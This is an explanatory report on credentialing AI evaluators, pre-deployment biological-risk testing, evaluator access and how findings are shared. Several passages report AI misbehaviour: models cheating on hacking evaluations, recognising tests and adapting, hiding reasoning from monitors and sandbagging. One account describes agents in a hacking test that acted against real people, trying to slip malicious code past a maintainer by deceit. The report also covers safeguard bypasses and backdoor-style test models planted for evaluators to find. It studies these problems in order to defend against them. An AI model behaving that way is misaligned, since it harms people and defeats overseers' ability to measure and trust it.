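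Any government can see how well a laboratory performed in the examinations, but the OPCW does not reveal which laboratories worked on a particular case. The laboratories also sign strict confidentiality agreements.

Designation does not make a laboratory independent of its own government. Many of the 29 designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, and the list includes laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly deals with this by requiring at least two designated laboratories to analyse any sample that leaves the site. A government that pressured its own laboratory would risk another country's laboratory contradicting the result. An AI network could use the same safeguard for institutes that answer to ministers, if developers gave more than one institute access to each model.

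### What a pass proves

Suppose an examiner hides one problem in each test and grants a credential after three detections in a row. An evaluator that finds such problems 80% of the time has about a 51% chance of passing (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance is about 86% for an evaluator that finds 95% of them and 12.5% for one that finds only half.

The test mostly keeps out very weak evaluators and is poor at separating mediocre ones from good ones. If half of the applicants detect 80% of problems and half detect 95%, about 63% of those who pass will be the better kind, compared with 50% if there were no test. Three successes in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as low as 37%. To demonstrate a rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, an evaluator would need 59 detections in a row.

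Nobody is likely to prepare 59 test models for every applicant. Regular retesting is more practical and adds evidence each year. After six tests, the 80% evaluator has only a 26% chance of a perfect record, compared with 74% for the 95% evaluator. About a quarter of the good evaluators will still have failed at least one test, which is a reason to prefer temporary suspension to a permanent ban. But forgiving one miss in three tests would raise the weaker evaluator's chance of passing from 51% to about 90%.

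These figures assume that every hidden problem is equally hard to find and that one result doesn't affect the next. They also leave out false alarms. An evaluator that declared every model dangerous would pass every time, so the examiner has to mix in clean models and penalise false alarms. An evaluator that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would make no errors on three clean models about 73% of the time.

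### Planting something for the evaluator to find

In AI, the known sample could be a model with a planted capability. An examiner might teach an open-weight model an invented, harmless laboratory technique, then train it to act as if it knew nothing about the technique unless a prompt contained a certain phrase. The evaluator would receive this model and some unaltered ones, without being told which was which, and would have to draw out the hidden skill. Because the technique is harmless, the examiner wouldn't have to create a dangerous model to test whether an evaluator can find one.

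In a related trial in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The trial can't supply a pass rate because it involved only one model and four teams, and it tested for an objective rather than a capability. But it suggests that a grade partly measures access, so a credential ought to record what access the evaluator had when it passed.

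Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those for forensic laboratories. Where possible, the examiner would hide the tests in routine work so that evaluators could not make a special effort. This would be difficult with AI. An evaluator knows when a famous company has sent it a new model. A disguised test model would have to arrive through the same channel and behave plausibly in every other respect, so the developer would probably have to cooperate.

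A model is also a less stable test sample than a flask of contaminated water. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organisations, notes that a model may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next because of an update, a changed setting or chance. The examiner would therefore have to measure how reliably the planted skill appears before marking an evaluator down for missing it. Evaluators might also learn to recognise traces of the extra training, which would help them in the examination but not in finding a capability that arose naturally. Once evaluators have discussed a test model with each other, the examiner can't use it again.

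Evaluators already face a similar problem with their own questions, since a developer could train a model on them. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* says that SecureBio keeps one set of tasks that it shows to nobody outside the organisation. It regularly compares models' scores on that set with their scores on tasks it has shared, because a mismatch may mean the shared tasks have leaked. It gives developers only summary scores, so they cannot train a model to do better on particular tasks. An examiner of evaluators would need to take much the same precautions.

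### New American laws

In 2026, California created a credential that developers do not have to use. Illinois required audits but did not require any named authority to approve the auditors. Kalkar and colleagues compared these laws with other American measures as they stood in October.

| Law or bill | Status | Who designates evaluators | Must developers use one? | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
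| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | No | The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | The same agency keeps a register | The duty to register falls on auditors | Registration by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organisations | No | Pilot scheme under the 2026 law |
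| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | No named authority; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months, for the largest frontier developers | Not in force |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI | The draft provides for audits of frontier models twice a year | Not in force |

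The 2028 deadline in the Californian law applies to the agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues describe it as a deadline for evaluators to obtain the designation, but the law sets no date for that. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider at least whether they can assess risks, employ people with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. An evaluator may take payment from that company at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

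The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that cover misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an evaluator's competence. The minimum criteria do not include a proficiency test, though the agency could add one. Without one, California would judge evaluators mostly on their own statements about themselves and the quality of their paperwork.

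An earlier version of the bill included a commission that would have written two levels of standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The first was a set of minimum standards based on existing law, and the second was a set of stricter safety standards for companies that wanted to exceed the minimum. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels.

Companies may still have a reason to hire a designated evaluator. In a California lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Connecticut offers verified companies some evidentiary support in civil cases. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but names no one to approve them, so a developer there could cite its auditor's California designation as evidence of competence.

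The federal proposals would combine the licence with the duty, but the Great American AI Act would make CAISI, the federal testing centre, the main licensing authority. That conflicts with Kalkar and colleagues' rule that a designating body should do no testing of its own. The draft would also override some state AI laws and protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

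### Europe's conditions for outside evaluators

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, but few have them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined places that write AI rules but have no frontier developer of their own. As of 30 July, only the European Union legally required the companies that build the models to evaluate them.

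The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the greatest risks, it calls for testing by independent outside evaluators as well as by the developer. These evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer decides whether an evaluator qualifies. It may do without one if its model is similar to another already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

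That last exemption is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage reduces outside testing. The EU AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators should have, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An official list of designated evaluators would at least make it harder for a developer to claim that it couldn't find one.

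### A standard that evaluators wrote for themselves

While legislators were drafting these rules, evaluators wrote their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has explained point by point how it complies.

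SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and another without safety filters or safety training, so that it can see what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards. If it thinks its access was insufficient, it says so in its public report. It sometimes takes money from companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and discloses whether it did. It keeps control of the methods and analysis. A developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous biological details, and states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

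These are good rules, but AEF-1 is the evaluator's own promise to follow them, whereas an OPCW designation is someone else's judgement. Outsiders have trouble checking that promise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, but had to rely on outward signs of access and independence because the contracts were confidential. The standard also fitted some projects badly because the forum had designed it for outsiders testing a developer's system.

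In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are too weak. He says the employment check misses pending job offers, recent jobs and past consulting, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father is also an investor in the company, and during the evaluation the sister offers her brother a much better-paid job. An evaluator may also be lenient simply because it wants access to the next model.

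As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the standard does require people to stand aside if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company. Several other loopholes look easy to close. A waiting period could cover recent employment, and evaluators could be required to report job offers. The hope of being invited back is harder to remove by disclosure, because every evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has it. Only a legal right of access, or having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, would deal with that.

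In its September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum added conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under these conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it or make its payment depend on its findings. The forum also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This would make a compromised evaluator easier to spot, though less so if all the evaluators use the same methods.

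### Credentials for an immature science

The main objection to credentialing evaluators is that it may be too early. A regulator that writes today's methods into its criteria gives evaluators a reason to keep using them after better ones appear, and the organisations that already use them will qualify most easily.

There is good evidence that the methods are immature. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national institutes, did not publish its first best practice for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, until July 2026. It covers ready-made tests that software can grade, mostly tests of what a model knows or can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, expert assessment of specialised work, and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than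 with, say, an internet search. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results.

A test of whether a model gives dangerous help with biology would need much of what has not yet been agreed. A credential based only on the agreed part would show that an evaluator can run a question-and-answer test competently, but a minister could easily think it showed more. The network warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily.

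The worry about incumbents is also reasonable. Kalkar and colleagues cite *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of how AI assurance might become a profession, for the finding that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the same names and donors through several members of the AI Evaluator Forum. For example, one member's chief executive used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and a board member of the evaluator METR was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, and so has little sympathy for organisations created because of them. Shared careers and donors mean that twelve evaluators may offer far fewer than twelve independent opinions, though they don't show that anyone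 softened a finding.

Kalkar and colleagues would reduce the first danger by introducing the credential in stages. At first, the authority would check expertise and quality controls, and it would require a particular method only after somebody had validated it. Evaluators would have to say when no reliable method existed for a question. Each designation would cover one kind of work. The authority would also inspect a sample of finished evaluations, including some chosen at random, and stop giving new work to evaluators with serious or repeated faults. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke a licence if an evaluator's methods became obsolete.

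Incumbents would keep their advantage even if no one issued credentials, because developers and ministers would go on choosing evaluators by reputation, which is even harder for a newcomer to acquire than a credential. An examination with known answers lets an unknown group in Nairobi or Jakarta show that it is as good as a famous one in London. The OPCW accepts applications from any laboratory in a member state and pairs newcomers with experienced laboratories for training. Brazil, Pakistan and Singapore have designated laboratories.

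Earning the credential is still expensive. The OPCW says that designation takes specialised infrastructure and long-term investment, and an AI evaluator would need computing power, secure premises and scarce staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and help fund them. Kalkar and colleagues would keep grant decisions separate from designation decisions, and would let a small evaluator submit detailed test protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations instead of running a compliance department.

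Much depends on who writes the examination. If established evaluators prepare all the test models, newcomers will have to think like them to pass. California's law requires its working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and critics already complain that these two groups are too close. The law requires the agency to consult consumer and labour organisations only "as appropriate". The working groups can include other people, and for a biology credential they would need practising virologists and laboratory biosafety officers.

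## What happens in a pre-deployment test

Suppose a developer plans to release a general-purpose model in six weeks, and an institute wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators have no agreed procedure for testing this, but the methods they have published have much in common. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) described its approach in October 2024 in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

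### Choosing a model and agreeing the scope

Institutes can't test every model. AISI has concentrated on models that it expects to match or beat the best existing ones, and it takes the computing power used in training as a rough guide. It accepts that this approach could miss other dangerous systems. Biological design tools are an obvious gap, because they often need little computing power and there are too many to test one by one.

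RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to narrow the list of tools with a Global Risk Index. According to Zakaria, the researchers found 1,131 tools, 890 of them through a literature search and the rest through experts and targeted searches. They thought 367 of these might be at the frontier, and picked 57 that covered a variety of tasks and designs. They rated each tool's misusable capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into a single score.

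RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 AI biological tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools are open source, so nobody can recall them.

The researchers scored the tools without querying them. A Red rating therefore means that a tool looks dangerous enough to examine closely, which Zakaria recommends doing urgently. It doesn't show that anyone has got dangerous help from the tool. The index also leaves about 310 possible frontier tools unscored.

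Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a single ranking soon goes out of date. Zakaria recommends periodic reassessment, and the panellist in New Delhi spoke of doing so every six months. RAND is building an observatory that would update the index continuously, with software finding and screening new tools before experts review them. RAND's public summary gives the totals but doesn't name the 13 Red tools or explain the weights behind their scores, and the observatory will share its detailed assessments only with trusted governments. Withholding these details avoids advertising the most dangerous tools but prevents outsiders from checking the ranking.

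Once the institute has chosen a model, it has to decide what to look for. AISI starts with a risk model, which describes how someone could cause harm and where AI would help them. The important question might be whether the AI can diagnose a failed experiment for a beginner trying to grow a virus, or whether it saves a trained virologist months of work.

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, recommends testing for capabilities instead of checking against a list of known pathogens. Biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a list can miss a new danger and give false reassurance. The paper suggests starting with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a disease that spreads between people can do far more damage than a toxin that doesn't.

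The developer and the institute then sign an agreement that sets out which version of the model the institute will test, for which risks, with what access and when. Kalkar and colleagues point out that developers largely control these terms at present, including which parts of the system evaluators may examine. An agreement might cover the chatbot but leave out the web search or laboratory software that customers will use with it. The institute could then carry out the agreed tests properly and still miss the most dangerous combination of chatbot and software.

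### Writing the plan first

AISI tries to finish its test plan before it receives the model. The plan describes the tasks, the scoring, and the people or older models that the new model will be compared with. It also includes a draft report showing what kinds of claims the results could support. Senior researchers and outside advisers review the plan while there is still time to fix it.

Writing the plan early also makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the result. If the institute decides beforehand that a certain score will trigger a deeper investigation, it can't easily dismiss that score later. AISI doesn't fix the exact prompts in advance, because evaluators have to learn how to get good work out of each new model.

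If evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions they later use for scoring, they will overestimate the model's general ability, so AISI keeps the practice tasks separate. Another common problem is that scores lack a comparison. If a model answers 60% of an institute's virology questions correctly, that means little unless the institute also knows how well virologists, or beginners with a search engine, do on the same questions.

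### What the evaluator is allowed to see

If a model refuses to answer a question about a virus, an evaluator with only an ordinary customer's access can't tell whether the model could have answered it. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse, helps the evaluator find out. Testing the planned release version then shows how well the safeguards work.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

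| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, helpful-only versions, and a way to turn filters off | An outline of the training topics, details of the safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | Basic assurance, enough for a minor update or a low-risk model |
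| AL2, "grey-box" | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind the model's words, and the responses of its filters | A detailed description of the developer's test methods | A better estimate of the most the model can do, suitable after a big jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal calculations, and freedom to choose how to retrain it | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | The most accurate assessment, suitable when a release decision depends on it |

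Fine-tuning (further training) matters especially for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can do it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The removal worked as a safeguard, but fine-tuning might undo it. An evaluator who could only ask the models questions would have overestimated the safeguard.

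A developer's internal documents help an evaluator interpret a low score. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a statement that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. The statement was of some use, but the full test reports would have let METR see whether OpenAI had tested the model hard enough.

According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. They think white-box access may suit cases where a release decision depends on the result, which is the situation the February proposal addresses. An institute whose findings could delay a release would therefore need more access than any outside evaluator had been given to a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think developers could already offer AL2 safely.

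Developers worry that deeper access will leak trade secrets. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. The evaluator can work through a restricted connection or at the developer's offices, so the model never leaves the company's computers.

### Running the tests against a deadline

AISI has described three rounds of testing. In the first, software runs and grades the tests, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If the results are worrying, evaluators spend another week or two manually trying new prompts and new ways around the safeguards. If there is a large jump in ability, they spend several more weeks on a third round with outside experts and may run a human uplift study, which compares people working with and without the model.

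The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. That would cover the first two rounds, but a model that needed all three could easily take longer. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short for AISI to complete even its automated round with the usual checks.

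The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and its partners published in 2025, shows what the automated round can achieve. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22% right on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got about 44% right and outscored 94% of the experts.

The 94% is the share of virologists whom o3 outscored, though the model still got more than half of the questions wrong. The transcript of the New Delhi panel garbles this figure. The test is good evidence that a model released in early 2025 could give expert-level written advice. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, and newer models are unlikely to know less. However, the test can't show whether a beginner who followed the advice would succeed in the lab. An uplift study could, but it takes too long for most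 release schedules.

AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. It uses them mainly to decide where to look more closely, and it doesn't yet know how often a longer investigation would confirm a reassuring automated result.

The amount of computing power used in a test also affects the result. Evaluators usually limit how long an AI agent (a model that can use tools and carry out tasks by itself) may work on a problem. AISI found that raising these limits changed how capable the agents seemed and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. If an institute sets a low limit to save money, a well-funded attacker may get more out of the model than the institute did.

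Models can also score too well by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and it treats the number of cases it found as a minimum because its detector can miss some. A model that gets the answer without solving the problem hasn't shown the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of the model's work, or search them with software, before they can trust a pass.

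Developers often keep training a model until shortly before its release, so an early copy gives evaluators more time but may differ from the final product. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will release, but nobody has worked out how similar the proxy needs to be.

### What a clean result proves

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have asked in the wrong way.

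Suppose evaluators make 300 attempts to get dangerous help from the release version, and all fail. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and none affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The evaluators can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%.

An upper limit of 1% on the success rate still allows for up to 10,000 successes in a million attempts. At a 1% success rate, one determined person who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, the evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts without a success.

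The calculation depends on assumptions that real tests often break:

- **Independence.** If the 300 attempts are really 10 prompts repeated 30 times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the evaluators have only 10 independent results. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 26%.
- **Accurate grading.** If the grader overlooks one success in five, the upper limit becomes about 1.2%. This matters much less than a lack of independence, unless the grader is very poor.
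- **Realistic attempts.** The evaluators' attempts have to resemble those of the people who will misuse the model. Attackers may know a trick that the evaluators don't, and once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it.
- **The same model.** The limit applies to the version and safeguards that the evaluators tested, and perhaps not to the version that the developer releases.

More attempts can't fix an unrealistic test. If none of the evaluators thinks of a particular trick, they will miss it in 30,000 attempts just as they would in 300. In that case, it is better to spend money on hiring different kinds of testers than on running the same software for longer.

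Grey-box access can also help by showing evaluators the probabilities behind a model's words. Charnock and colleagues note that these probabilities let evaluators estimate the model's performance more directly, with fewer samples. This would be useful when a harmful answer is too rare to turn up in a few hundred attempts, but it would not reveal how the model responds to prompts that nobody has tried.

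### From draft report to retest

After testing, the evaluators turn their scores and transcripts into a draft for the developer. The developer may be able to show that a grader misunderstood an answer or that the evaluators used the wrong settings. It can also ask them to remove trade secrets. In its public reports, SecureBio states how long it had with the model, and it issues a correction if it later finds a mistake.

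The institute and the developer need to agree on how much the developer sees. The developer needs enough detail to fix a weakness, but if the institute hands over all its questions and answers, it can't reuse them with confidence. Evaluators may also find something that involves national security, and AISI said in 2024 that it was still working out how to tell developers about such findings. Delays over what to share can use up the little time left before release.

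Repairs can still be unfinished when a model comes out, as they were with GPT-5. AISI had found more than a dozen weaknesses relevant to biological weapons before the release. In the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI said that one bypass AISI had found still got past every layer of protection and that the company was still patching it. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Whittaker describes such cooperation between developers and the British and American institutes as voluntary. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI and Anthropic let the institutes test several versions of their safeguards, and shared design details and known weaknesses. Testing successive versions lets evaluators check whether a repair has worked.

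A good retest begins with the attack that succeeded before, then moves on to variations of it. A developer can easily train a filter to block the exact prompts in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. The evaluators should also check that the repair hasn't created a new weakness.

Even careful, repeated repairs won't make the safeguards unbreakable. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal bypass, one that works across many harmful requests, had risen about 40-fold between two generations of models. Testers therefore learn more from the time and skill needed to break a safeguard than from whether anyone managed to break it.

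The developer may change the model again after the retest. Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should review an updated version before anyone applies the old finding to it. The developer could record a digital fingerprint of the file that the institute tested. If the released file has a different fingerprint, the institute knows that the file has changed, but not whether the change matters. It could then repeat a short set of automated tests and rerun the longer ones if the scores changed.

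If the developer still disputes a measurement, another evaluator can repeat the test, provided the developer has kept the old version available. Charnock and colleagues recommend such stable access partly because it stops developers from picking out their best results. Repeating the test won't help if both sides accept the measurement but disagree about how dangerous the model is. In that case, the decision belongs to whoever has the legal power to delay the release, or to the developer if nobody does.

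### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a model behaving as it would for a customer, which is becoming harder to assume. In December 2026, OpenAI said its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Unrealistic data or odd tool responses can reveal the test to the model.

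Institutes can't easily conceal their involvement by making the test setting realistic, either. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of its operators.

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested, and the earlier calculation doesn't account for this. If a model recognises all 300 attempts as tests and behaves cautiously for that reason, the results share a common cause, and the institute learns very little from them about ordinary use. Apollo Research raised this kind of concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seldom deceived anyone during testing. That could be because the model was honest or because it noticed the test.

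Evaluators have relied on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it is hiding what it can do. For example, a model might write that it knows an answer but will pretend not to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-deployment tests, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected.

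In one experiment, AISI gave models mathematics problems and stopped them from writing down their working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take up to about six. Newer models were also better at leaving particular thoughts out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do this over very long passages.

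These experiments measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they conceal things without being told to. Evaluators can still learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, but they can no longer treat its failure to mention a test as evidence that it hasn't detected one.

More realistic tests and deeper access would both help. An evaluator who can retrain the model may bring out an ability it was holding back, and one who can examine its internal calculations may find signs of "sandbagging", or deliberately performing below its real ability. Researchers have mostly tried these internal methods on open models, so their reliability on the strongest closed models is uncertain. Institutes therefore have a good reason to ask for AL3 access before they depend on it for a release decision.

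### When the test is dangerous

Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards and give it powerful tools to find out the most it can do. In August 2026, AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that during one such evaluation, a hacking test in July, several AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

The evaluation covered 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into public software and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped the evaluation within about an hour of noticing the problem and has found no evidence of real harm.

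AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters for hacking, as it usually did in such tests. Some runs contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the right instructions, so the mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

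Mythos 5 took part in 43 of the runs and misbehaved in nine, or about one in five. That rate isn't a reliable guide to other settings, because the conditions were unusual and the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left on the internet. AISI also can't be sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. Before resuming most of its work, the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reviewed how it designs them. Before the incident, staff had to rely on general security monitoring, which detected the unusual traffic only after the agent had acted. In October, AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation of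 the models' behaviour, but it insisted that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves.

Other evaluators have had similar trouble. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, meant to keep an evaluation off the internet but set up the environment wrongly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for such incidents, including checking that the monitors themselves work, strengthening containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government.

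Some of the new controls make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail at something a real attacker's agent could do, and the institute would then underestimate the danger. AISI now expects its staff to justify internet access each time, which seems a reasonable compromise. For many tasks, evaluators could instead supply copies of the websites and tools the agent needs.

Biology tests carry a different danger, because the evaluators may produce dangerous knowledge. AISI uses harmless tasks as stand-ins where a direct test would be too risky, and asks specialists whether the stand-ins are good enough. Retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities can also leave the institute with a more dangerous model than it received. SecureBio reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if the protections against misuse of its testing are inadequate. If a test gives an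 agent control of laboratory equipment or lets it order materials, a person should approve each step that has a physical effect.

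## Which findings go to whom

After a test, evaluators may have a transcript that shows exactly how to get past a model's biology safeguards. Publishing it would spread the method and might show rivals how the developer built the model. If only the developer sees it, other developers can't check their own models for the same weakness, and outsiders can't prepare for misuse or judge the test.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious people could use it, or it is commercially sensitive. Who can safely receive a finding depends on which reason applies. A working way to bypass a model's safeguards is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, while the amount of computing power behind a model is valuable to a competitor but can be shared with a health ministry without harm. Some findings are therefore safe to share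 with a foreign government but not with another developer.

Anthropic's solution is to let outside evaluators see the private material and publish their conclusions. Without those conclusions, the public has little information about how companies behave. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. These scores measure only the written policies. A company may behave better or worse than its policy, and outsiders can't tell which because they see only the policy.

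### Sorting by type of information

The most detailed scheme for biology comes from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member companies and divides 18 types of information into three tiers.

Eleven types of information are normally public, including the research question, the field of biology, an outline of the method, the background of any human participants, the models tested, some example tasks, the headline findings and the study's limitations. Evaluators who use a public benchmark should report their methods and results in full. For a private one, they should publish a sample question after removing any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus.

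Four types of information would go only to a trusted network, which could include government agencies, vetted researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. These are the full threat model (a description of how someone could cause harm with the model's help), the detailed methods, the detailed analysis, and an outline of any "model enhancements", such as further training or extra tools, that the evaluators used to bring out the model's abilities.

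The last three types are private: specific weaknesses in a model, the data that made it better at a biology benchmark, and private datasets. They would go only to those who need them for a decision, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. The developer or evaluator may share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

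Eight of the 18 types can change tier depending on the result. For example, evaluators should normally name the model, but not if doing so would reveal that it has a weakness that seriously increases biological risk. The Frontier Model Forum worries about "attention hazards" as well as information hazards, because even a report without a usable method might give someone the idea of trying.

The experts consulted disagreed on some points. Many wanted evaluators to publish their enhancement techniques, because a test score means little if nobody knows how hard the evaluators tried. As a compromise, evaluators might publish the number of hours they spent and their general approach. Some experts also wanted more openness when evaluators say that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, evaluators might publish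 little more than the overall risk level.

That last rule is sensible for a single report, but if safe models get ten pages and dangerous ones get one line, attackers comparing reports will know which models to try. An institute could avoid this by first publishing the same short form for every model and adding details later.

The advice on naming models is also hard to apply to a model already on sale. The Forum favours naming such models, partly so that outside security experts can help, but it opposes publishing that a particular model has a serious weakness. Deciding whether to name a model is easier before release, when few people outside the developer and the institute need the name.

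### Sorting by audience

Kalkar and colleagues start from what each audience has to do with a finding. Their scheme has five levels.

- **Full findings.** The assessed company and the body that designates evaluators receive the whole record, including confidential material. If the company has to correct something, the relevant regulator or court receives it too.
- **Case-specific findings.** An arbitrator or expert panel that is settling a dispute receives the parts that bear on it.
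- **Deployment-relevant findings.** A business that builds on someone else's model learns how the model performs in its own product, but not the developer's trade secrets. Insurers and buyers receive findings on the same basis.
- **Aggregate findings.** Standards bodies, policymakers and researchers who check test methods receive anonymous information about common failures and about how well evaluators perform.
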